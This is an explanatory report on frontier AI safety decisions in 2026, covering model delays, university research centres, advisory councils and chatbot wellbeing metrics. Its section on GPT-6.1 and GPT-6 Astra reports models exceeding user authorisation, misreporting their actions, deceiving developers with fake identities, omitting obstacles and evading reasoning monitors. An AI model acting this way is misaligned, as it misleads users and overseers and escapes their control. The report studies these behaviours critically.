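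Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was delaying pretraining of a new model by six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. It may extend this delay. Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models, with no end date, because its filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable ones. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

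A company can benefit from a model without releasing it. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased model, Model 2, which it had no plans to offer to customers. Anthropic's staff were already using it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such a company gives up some sales but may still get ahead in research. It also still faces the dangers of internal use, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

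### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it went beyond what the user had authorised and did not accurately report what it had done.

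The model could handle complex tasks with less supervision, which would have most helped users who want to hand over a long job and do something else. They were also the most exposed to its faults, because a user who isn't watching an agent relies on it to stay within the job and report accurately on what it did.

The standard set by GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, depends on whose tests are used. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. But on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. For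 example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. A 0% rate on one company test is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in other settings.

Seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights the system card's findings that the new model showed more signs of knowing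 when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI withheld one model partly because of how that model reported its work, then released another that was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of reporting. This may be reasonable, because failing to mention a missing file is less serious than giving a false account of one's actions, and the extra instructions help. But an outsider would need GPT-6.1's scores and OpenAI's pass mark to judge whether the company applied the same standard to both models.

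### How much time a delay buys

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", given how close the leading companies are. If a rival is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half the lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities, and its median was 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

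At that rate, dangerous capabilities arrive about one day later for every 14 to 21 days that Anthropic waits. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued its research. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a company that delays can lose much of its lead while hardly slowing the technology. This gives companies another reason not to want to wait alone.

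The estimate measures time, not safety. The benefit could last for years if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, but even a long delay will have achieved little if its security is no better in January.

Anthropic's other experiment may have a larger effect. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. If Anthropic keeps doing this as AI takes over more of the research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The paper explains that researchers lose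 little by waiting because they carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Lifland wants a longer one. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

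### Did the standards work?

If written standards caused the pauses, companies should have paused when a rule required it, and for the reason stated in the rule. OpenAI's slowdown on Astra fits this explanation well. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and OpenAI announced it the day after concluding that it could not rule out a Critical capability. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 also supports the explanation. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to let poor results on deception block a launch, and such results blocked this one in September 2026, a day before the company's annual developer conference.

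Anthropic's record fits less well. In February it weakened its written promise to pause, but it then paused in the summer and again in November. Anyone relying on the policy's text would have expected less restraint as the year went on.

The incidents explain more of this. Anthropic's summer pause followed two of them. OpenAI told reporters that its August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), but in its own announcement it listed the breach first among the reasons for slowing down. Immediately after the breach, it had also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Both the framework, which gave OpenAI a rule for Astra, and the breach, which showed that its existing precautions had failed, seem to have mattered.

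The November delay is the hardest for this explanation to account for, because Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to it. Anthropic did, however, have a reputation to repair. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading that month. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the delay.

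One morning's share price proves little, and investors do not always reward caution. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that some Anthropic investors had wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, and quotes another who found them credible. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, some users said they would switch to Anthropic. A company that holds back a model can therefore lose customers to a competitor, even one that has asked everyone to slow down.

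Some readers doubted that the November delay was real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Anthropic's staffing changes suggest that the delay was real. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A company would hardly do this just for appearances. The original training schedule would settle the question, and an embedded assessor (an outside evaluator with staff-like access) could ask to see it.

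### Should companies make these decisions alone?

Many who welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 were uneasy that the decision had been left to OpenAI. Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, companies that are behind have a strong incentive to ignore safety concerns and catch up. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

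In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applies the same objection to Anthropic. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. A general slowdown could protect that lead. This does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules.

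The case for leaving the decision with the company is that it knows the model best and can act fastest. OpenAI slowed work on Astra within a day of its finding, while a government agency with a formal procedure might need months. But Lifland and Amodei both want the government to have the power to block releases and internal training. Lifland accepts that officials would have to make contested judgements, because the science of measuring these risks is still poor.

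These positions are compatible. A company has to be able to stop its own model quickly, and an outside body can have a separate power to stop it. Neither should be able to overrule the other's block, as with the two checks on a coding agent's commands, so a regulator could not order a company to release a model the company thinks is unsafe.

An outside rule would also make a company's rivals wait, which the company cannot do by itself. The lawsuits and official investigations of 2026 may already have raised the expected penalty for carelessness, but they come after the harm and do not reach every developer. A purely American rule would not reach every developer either. Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China,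 so it would probably need an agreement between the two countries.

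## What do university centres and outside advisers add, and how independent are they?

University researchers and outside advisers can study questions that no launch depends on and publish answers a company may dislike, but they cannot stop a release. They are less free to study and publish when the company pays for the work, controls the data or may one day employ them.

### Four university programmes

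Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published the 2026 report by Zhao and colleagues. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, developed around the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Fluid Interfaces group at the MIT Media Lab, a design and technology laboratory, studies how chatbots affect their users. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, in England, has a background in safety engineering. Ibrahim Habli, who wrote the critique of AI safety cases with Feakins and Morgan, has led its research.

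| | Mission | Who works there | Main funding | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AI research, teaching and policy that improve people's lives | Computer scientists, doctors, lawyers, social scientists | University money, gifts, grants, corporate members | Surveys, policy briefs, a yearly index of AI progress |
| Berkeley CHAI | AI that is provably beneficial to people | Mainly computer scientists, with some economists and philosophers | Mostly philanthropic grants | Mathematical models, algorithms, trained researchers |
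| MIT Media Lab (Fluid Interfaces) | Technology that supports thinking and wellbeing | Designers, engineers, researchers in psychology | Member companies and grants | Prototypes and experiments with users |
| York Centre for Assuring Autonomy | Justified confidence in AI and autonomous systems | Safety engineers, computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers | Lloyd's Register Foundation (a charity) and the university | Methods and guidance for safety cases |

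CHAI's work is the most mathematical. In 2017 its researchers published the "off-switch game", a model of when a machine would let a person turn it off. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to an agent's user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks first, and the user blocks the action whenever it is bad, the average rises to 6. An agent that is unsure what its user wants therefore has a reason to ask, even if no rule requires it.

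That reason is weaker when the user is a poor judge. The testers in Anthropic's coding experiment refused only about 14% of dangerous commands. If a user approves every good action and blocks 14% of the bad ones, asking is worth about 2.6, which is 0.6 more than not asking, and the interruption could easily outweigh that gain. The theory gives designers a goal, but someone still has to measure how well users judge.

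HAI and the York centre differ most in what they accept as evidence. Zhao and colleagues favour evidence of how a system affects the people who use it. They distrust standard benchmarks because test questions leak into training data and a single score leaves out much of what users care about. Instead, they want companies to test models in real workflows and track customer experience, employees' wellbeing and whether people's skills grow or fade. They also support "centaur evaluations", in which a person and a model solve a task together.

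Engineers at the University of York start from a claim and ask what would justify it. Their machine learning method, AMLAS, follows a component from its safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment. At each stage, the team writes down the argument linking its evidence to its claim.

Suppose both centres examined the study in the paracetamol safety case, in which four of 200 parents typed the child's weight in pounds. An HAI researcher might ask whether the other 196 gave the right dose and would manage better next time. This approach can miss a rare, serious error when the average result is good. A York engineer would begin with the four. In so small a study, the true error rate could plausibly be 5% rather than 2%, so the engineer would want to know what stops the error from reaching the child. However, the engineer's approach can produce a well-argued safety case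 for a chatbot that parents find useless.

### The MIT and OpenAI studies of emotional use

The best-known collaboration between a frontier company and a university group is OpenAI's work with the MIT Media Lab on how ChatGPT affects users' emotional wellbeing. A new voice feature prompted OpenAI's first study of the subject. During a demonstration in May 2024, the voice sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious that OpenAI cut the sound, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies, one by OpenAI and one with the Media Lab.

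OpenAI ran the first study on its own platform. It compared heavy users of the voice feature, defined as anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of messages on at least one day, with a random sample of other voice users. A language model checked more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. No employee read the conversations. OpenAI also surveyed both groups and got 4,076 replies.

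Emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small number of users. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, most almost never set off most of the 25 checks, while a few set off some of them in more than half of their conversations. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, reports nearly 40 million interactions, which probably refers to the 36 million individual checks run, about 12 per conversation.

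The MIT team ran the second study, a randomised trial. It recruited 2,539 people and paid them $100 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned each person to text only, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or whatever they liked. This made nine groups. By the end, 981 participants remained, an average of 109 per group.

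| Comparison | What the trial found | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before and after | Less lonely, but socialised less | No, because nobody went without ChatGPT |
| Longer use against shorter use | Lonelier and less social; the heaviest users were also more dependent | No, because participants chose how long to use it |
| Voice against text, for equal time | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use; long use of the neutral voice went with less socialising and more problematic use | Partly |
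| Personal topics against free choice, for equal time | More loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use; the differences faded with long use | Partly |

The last two rows are marked "partly" because the analysis adjusts for time spent talking. If an engaging voice keeps people talking for longer, and longer use makes them lonelier, comparing people who talked for equally long would hide some of the harm. This is a real possibility, because the group with the engaging voice and no set topic was the most common among the tenth of participants with the heaviest use.

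Another weakness is that three in five recruits did not finish. If lonelier people dropped out of some groups more than others, the groups were no longer comparable. The study covered only adults and conversations in English, and four weeks may be too short for a slow harm to appear.

### What company data made possible

A university could have paid the trial's participants itself, since 981 payments of $100 come to about $98,000, but it could not have bought the ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI could follow the same users for months, compare what about 400 of them said in the survey with how they talked to ChatGPT, and set up trial accounts in which the ordinary product had a different personality.

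Company data matter most for rare problems. If one user in 100 becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot, a trial group of 109 would contain about one such person, and a third of groups that size would contain none. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would mean 4 million such people, enough to study in detail.

The trial also showed that the platform data could mislead readers about the effect of voice. In an early sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most of the emotional signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, the text chatbot's replies showed such signs more often than those of either voice version. Perhaps people who want an emotional conversation choose voice, and the voice itself has less effect than Phang and colleagues had expected.

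OpenAI also did not know users' gender or how familiar they were with AI, and it could not tell whether a change in someone's conversations came from the chatbot or from events in that person's life. It kept only the results of the checks, which was a sensible way to protect privacy but means no outsider can reread the conversations to see whether the language model labelled them correctly. OpenAI did publish the instructions for the checks, so other researchers can apply them to conversations that people donate.

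Phang and colleagues wrote that users should know about, and agree to, any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. OpenAI's product tests are hard to reconcile with this principle. The company intended its A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update to test a product, not anyone's emotions, but the update could still affect the emotions of the people who received it. Research on emotional wellbeing did not yet feed into release checks, so the collaboration could add to what the company knew without changing what it launched.

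### OpenAI's council on wellbeing

Advisers can be closer to product decisions than academic researchers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group to advise the company, ask it questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. The council initially had eight members, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. They included specialists in child development, digital mental health and the effects of social media. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* noted criticism that none was a suicide prevention specialist. OpenAI separately consults clinicians, including some who work in crisis intervention, through its Global Physician Network.

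OpenAI has said that individual council members helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the message a parent receives when a teenager seems to be in distress. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it said it had also worked with the council on a "trusted contact" feature, which lets an adult name someone to be notified if the adult may need support. In these cases OpenAI had already decided to act, and the experts helped it carry out those decisions well.

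The planned "adult mode" was a harder test, because the question was whether to offer the feature at all. Altman announced in October 2025, the month the council began, that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, the members unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared the feature would encourage emotional dependence and minors would get round the age checks. OpenAI kept working on it after the objection, and a spokesperson described the coming release to reporters, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

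In March OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. Six months later it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The council had wanted this result, but so had others. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that employees had doubts and that investors saw little benefit and a risk to the company's reputation. Engineers had trouble keeping illegal scenarios out of the output, and the age-prediction system misclassified about one user in ten. The council's advice may have influenced the decision, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

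The public learned of the objection from a newspaper. In its description of the council, OpenAI does not promise to publish the council's advice or to explain a decision to reject it. It does say, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", which is proper, since eight part-time advisers should not take the blame for a product they do not control. But if the advice stays private, the company can mention the council only when the two agree.

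A group of mathematicians has chosen a more open arrangement. OpenAI began working with them in September 2026, after one of its models solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The group has nine unpaid members, belongs to no company and will advise any AI developer that asks. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it, and the members plan to publish their recommendations, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). Their subject makes openness easier, because advice about how to announce a proof seldom threatens a product. Still, a wellbeing council could also publish its general recommendations and keep only unreleased product details confidential.

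### Membership fees, grants, credits and jobs

HAI produced Zhao and colleagues' report for executives through its Corporate Members Program. The report presents human-centred AI as a "competitive advantage" and warns that neglecting users leads to lawsuits and support costs. It also criticises companies for often keeping the details of their safety testing private, and criticises the fact that a few of them decide how models represent everyone else's values. Corporate membership therefore seems to have influenced the choice of audience and argument more than it softened the criticism. It may also influence which projects a centre chooses not to start, which a finished report cannot show.

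Funders outside the AI companies have interests too. CHAI has relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose concern about catastrophic risks from AI influenced what the whole field studied. York's main funder, Lloyd's Register Foundation, owns a business that sells inspection and assurance services, so the foundation could gain if more industries demand safety cases. These interests don't make the research wrong, but a centre's independence is safer with several funders who want different things than with one, however well-meaning.

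Companies also give researchers free credits for using their models. Unlike cash grants, these credits work only with the donor's products. They are useful for small projects, but a laboratory that needs them for its main experiments has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor, which can decline to renew them.

Outside researchers probably depend on the companies most for data, because no one else can supply it. OpenAI's concern about its new voice feature helped determine what the 2025 studies examined. The researchers publicly registered the trial's questions before they began, which made it harder for anyone to drop an unwelcome result. Phang and colleagues describe no such registration for the analysis of OpenAI's own data.

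People also move from universities to the companies. Sara Johansen directed clinical innovation at a Stanford mental health laboratory, according to Stanford HAI's *Sara Johansen*, and was one of the council's original eight members. By August 2026 she was OpenAI's head of mental health and wellbeing product policy, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). Anca Dragan, who worked on CHAI's off-switch game, went to Google DeepMind to lead work on safety and alignment.

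Such moves can do a lot of good. Johansen can now help make policy that she could previously only comment on. But those who stay outside lose a colleague and may wonder whether blunt criticism would spoil their own chances of such a job. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for the professional evaluators it lets inside, but OpenAI's published account of the council mentions neither.

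### How three companies write about safety

Researchers can also depend on companies for vocabulary. In *What is Safety?*, a paper for CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 public documents, 25 each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", selected relevant documents, and finished collecting in July 2025. They coded what the documents covered and how the wording presented the company's role.

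The three companies wrote a great deal about responsibility, which they divided among themselves, users, governments and civil society. They wrote much less clearly about accountability, meaning who must answer for past harm. Google, for example, urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible. All three welcomed collaboration but kept the power to set priorities.

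De and colleagues also examine two common ways of arguing about safety. One is to describe safety as a process that never ends, because nobody can predict every use of a model before release. This is true, but it also gives a company an excuse before anything goes wrong. The other is to compare AI with nuclear power and aviation. The comparison gives AI companies some of those industries' reputation for care, although a nuclear operator needs a licence, which a regulator can refuse.

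De and colleagues warn researchers in human-computer interaction that adopting these definitions uncritically can reproduce the companies' priorities. For example, a university team that tested a chatbot only for the severe risks OpenAI tracks could report good results even if the chatbot gave parents the wrong dose of paracetamol. They ask researchers to examine who benefits from a definition and who it leaves out. They also want conferences to examine their own sponsorship, and point to FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing that restricts corporate money.

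The analysis has limits, most of which De and colleagues acknowledge. Public documents show how a company wants to appear rather than what its staff do, and another reader might interpret the same sentences differently. The researchers also began with a broad idea of safety that includes equal access and inclusion, so documents about preventing catastrophe were likely to look narrow to them. They collected the documents before the pauses and cancelled release of 2026, when companies made real sacrifices. Their point about accountability has held up best, because the breach at Hugging Face made it urgent to know who is accountable for harm, and OpenAI's own safety documents cannot settle that.

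### Can researchers do without company access?

A company insider could reply that this kind of independence is easy to keep but not very useful. Researchers without access cannot test unreleased models, and such models caused the Hugging Face breach. They also cannot see how ordinary users behave with a product. They can also be too slow. No university could have designed an experiment, got ethical approval and recruited participants in the few days before OpenAI withdrew its worst GPT-4o update.

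Outsiders can study how a released model affects people quite well without the company's help. De and colleagues needed only a search engine. Conlon and Schwardmann compared models from many rival companies, which a single developer probably would not have arranged. Much of the best evidence on flattery comes from experiments in which researchers wrote the chatbots' instructions and recruited participants themselves. But outsiders need the company to find out how common an effect is among real users, or what a model can do before it is released.

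In judging what university centres add and how independent they are, the terms of their access to a company matter more than whether they have it. A university should be able to choose its own question, publish whatever it finds after a short check for private data and security risks, and pay its staff with money from outside the company. The company should agree to these terms before anyone has seen a result. Some researchers should also refuse access, so that the field always has people who can criticise a company without risking their access.

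Repeating the 2025 trial would be a good way to try such terms. The trial tested ChatGPT in the GPT-4o period, so its results may not hold for newer models. A university could repeat it on each new default model with the same questionnaires and add a group that uses no chatbot. Testing would take 28 days, less than the six weeks by which Anthropic delayed one training run.

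## How do companies measure whether their products harm or help users?

A trial that follows people for four weeks comes fairly close to measuring how a chatbot affects their lives. AI companies mostly rely on quicker, cheaper and less direct measures. If a parent asks a chatbot about paracetamol for their child, for example, the outcome that matters is whether the child gets a safe dose, and the company almost never finds that out. It knows how the model answered similar questions in tests, and perhaps that the parent tapped the thumbs-up button.

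The table lists six common kinds of measure, starting with the furthest from real outcomes.

| Measure | What it can miss | How the number could improve without helping anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on simulated conversations | What real users write, and what they do afterwards | The company trains the model on conversations that resemble the test |
| Expert ratings of answers | Whether the user understands and follows the advice | The company picks easier questions |
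| Satisfaction and return visits | Harm that users enjoy or never notice | The chatbot becomes more flattering |
| Rates of distress in live conversations | People who hide their distress, and whether the chatbot caused it | The company narrows its definition of distress |
| Surveys of users | People who have left, and the cause of any change | The company surveys only those who still use the product |
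| Randomised trials | Rare harms and slow ones | The company publishes only the outcomes that improved |

### Test scores and clinicians' ratings

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports results from three of these measures for the same update, so readers can compare them. The October 2025 update changed how GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, responded to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, trained the model to follow them, and counted the answers that fell short.

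| Subject | Fall in bad answers on automated tests | Estimated fall in live conversations | Fall in clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% (from 73% of answers to 8%) | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | About 80% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the update with the older GPT-4o, while the tests and live estimates compared it with the August version of GPT-5, so the clinicians' column is not directly comparable with the others. For psychosis and mania, about 11% of the earlier bad answers remained in the tests, but about 35% remained in live conversations. The test scores alone would therefore make the update look more effective than it was.

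One likely reason is how OpenAI chose the test conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that staff built the new tests around cases that existing models handled badly. This makes sense because a test that every model passes cannot show which is better. But tests built from the old model's failures include few of the new model's, so the new model will tend to look better than it is.

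Other language models graded the answers by checking whether each one broke OpenAI's rules. They can grade thousands of answers overnight, but an answer can comply with every rule and still be useless. For example, a chatbot that gave each unhappy user only a hotline number might score well.

Clinicians can notice that kind of failure, but they often disagree. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers for OpenAI and reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of them, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Because experts disagree about roughly a quarter of answers, a score of 97% mainly shows that the model follows OpenAI's guides.

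OpenAI has since tried to test for danger that builds up slowly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. With the summaries, GPT-5.5 Instant gave safe answers 39% more often in simulated suicide and self-harm cases, and 52% more often when the user might hurt someone else. OpenAI didn't publish the starting scores, so readers can't tell how often the model now answers safely. A 50% improvement could mean going from 20% safe answers to 30%, or from 60% to 90%.

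The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. If a summary wrongly recorded that someone had talked about violence, ChatGPT could treat an innocent question as suspicious.

### Satisfaction and time spent

OpenAI also checked whether users preferred ordinary replies with or without the summaries, and found no meaningful difference. Satisfaction data is useful for checking whether a safety measure has made the product worse for everyone else. Satisfaction is a much poorer goal, as OpenAI learned in April 2025 when an A/B test favoured a flattering model.

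Time spent is just as ambiguous. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters report, covers OpenAI's first study of teenage use, which found an average of under 15 minutes a day. Fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours without stopping. But 2% of 10 million teenagers would be 200,000 people, so an average like this can hide those most at risk.

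OpenAI also reported that teenagers took a break or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. But many conversations end within any given five minutes, even without a reminder. To find out whether the reminder works, OpenAI would have to show it to a random half of the eligible users and compare how soon each half stopped.

### How many users show signs of distress?

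In its October 2025 post, OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If these rates had not changed, about 630,000 of them would have shown signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.35 million would have shown signs of heightened attachment. Some people belong to more than one group, so the figures cannot be added together.

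To make the estimates, OpenAI defined the signs in its guides and used a detection system to look for them in real conversations. Like the filters that block dangerous requests, the system raises some false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 500 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. If the system finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 other people, it flags 700 in total, or 0.07%. If it wrongly flags 600 others, the total rises to 0.10%, even though the same number of users show signs and the system correctly classifies 99.94% of those who don't. OpenAI's post gives no error rates, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower than 0.07%.

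The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT contributed to the distress. Some people would have psychosis or suicidal thoughts even if they never used a chatbot, and a chatbot may help a person in crisis.

These appear to be the latest rates OpenAI has published. When they came out more than a year ago, Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release new data within six months to a year to show whether the changes to the model had reduced harm. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report on violence prevention, due in early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). It will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI has not said whether the report will include new rates of psychosis or attachment.

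OpenAI has so far given only one figure, which is that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. A higher number could mean that OpenAI had found more dangerous people or that it had reported more harmless ones, and nobody can tell which without knowing what happened after the referrals.

Changes in future rates may also not reflect changes in users' wellbeing. If ChatGPT gained 300 million healthy users, the 0.07% rate would fall to about 0.05% with just as many people in distress. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which someone is fixating on violence, which would reduce the number of alarming messages whether or not the person calmed down. OpenAI has warned that later measurements may not be comparable because its definitions will change. It could largely solve this problem by applying the old and new definitions to the same month of conversations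 and publishing both results.

### Figures from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic reports emotional and personal use of Claude as a share of conversations, not of users. In 2025, it found that 2.9% of conversations on its free and Pro plans were emotional or personal, and most of these were about coaching or relationships with other people. Less than 0.1% of all conversations involved romantic or sexual role play.

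Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations provides the closest match to OpenAI's figures. The rates for severe cases come from The Decoder and appear in the table as percentages.

| What the company looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of conversations | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Not given | 0.01% |
| ChatGPT: suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Not given | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
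| ChatGPT: heightened attachment | 0.15% | Not given | 0.03% |
| Claude: could distort the user's view of reality | Not given | 0.08% (1 in 1,300) | Not given |
| Claude: could distort value judgements | Not given | 0.05% (1 in 2,100) | Not given |
| Claude: could distort actions | Not given | 0.02% (1 in 6,000) | Not given |

The 0.07% and the 0.08% measure different things, so they don't show that the two products are about equally risky. OpenAI looked for signs of illness in the user, while Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could mislead someone. OpenAI's figure is also a share of users in a week, while the other is a share of conversations. A person who has 20 conversations in a week, each with a 1 in 1,300 chance of a severe problem, has about a 1.5% chance of at least one. In practice the problems probably cluster in a few people, so the share of Claude users affected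 could be well below that.

Milder forms were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that the overall rate rose over time, which is a good reason to publish such figures regularly.

Anthropic has also used live conversations to change a model. It sampled a million of them from March and April 2026 and looked at when Claude flattered people who wanted personal advice. It then wrote artificial conversations based on those situations and trained Opus 4.7 on them. When people asked about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other subjects, so it is less likely to have only learned to pass one test.

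Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* reports scores for long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, with 95% confidence intervals, which OpenAI's October post lacks. But its sycophancy charts only compare models with one another, so readers can't tell how often the best model flatters people. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic has let a few outside research groups write questions for Claude to answer about a sample of real conversations.

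Google appears not to have published comparable rates for Gemini.

### What a clean test result allows

Suppose testers hold 10,000 independent conversations about suicide with a chatbot and find no dangerous answer. By the same calculation as in the paracetamol safety case, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If users have 100 million similar conversations, they could still receive up to about 30,000 dangerous answers.

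| Tests with no failures | Highest likely failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
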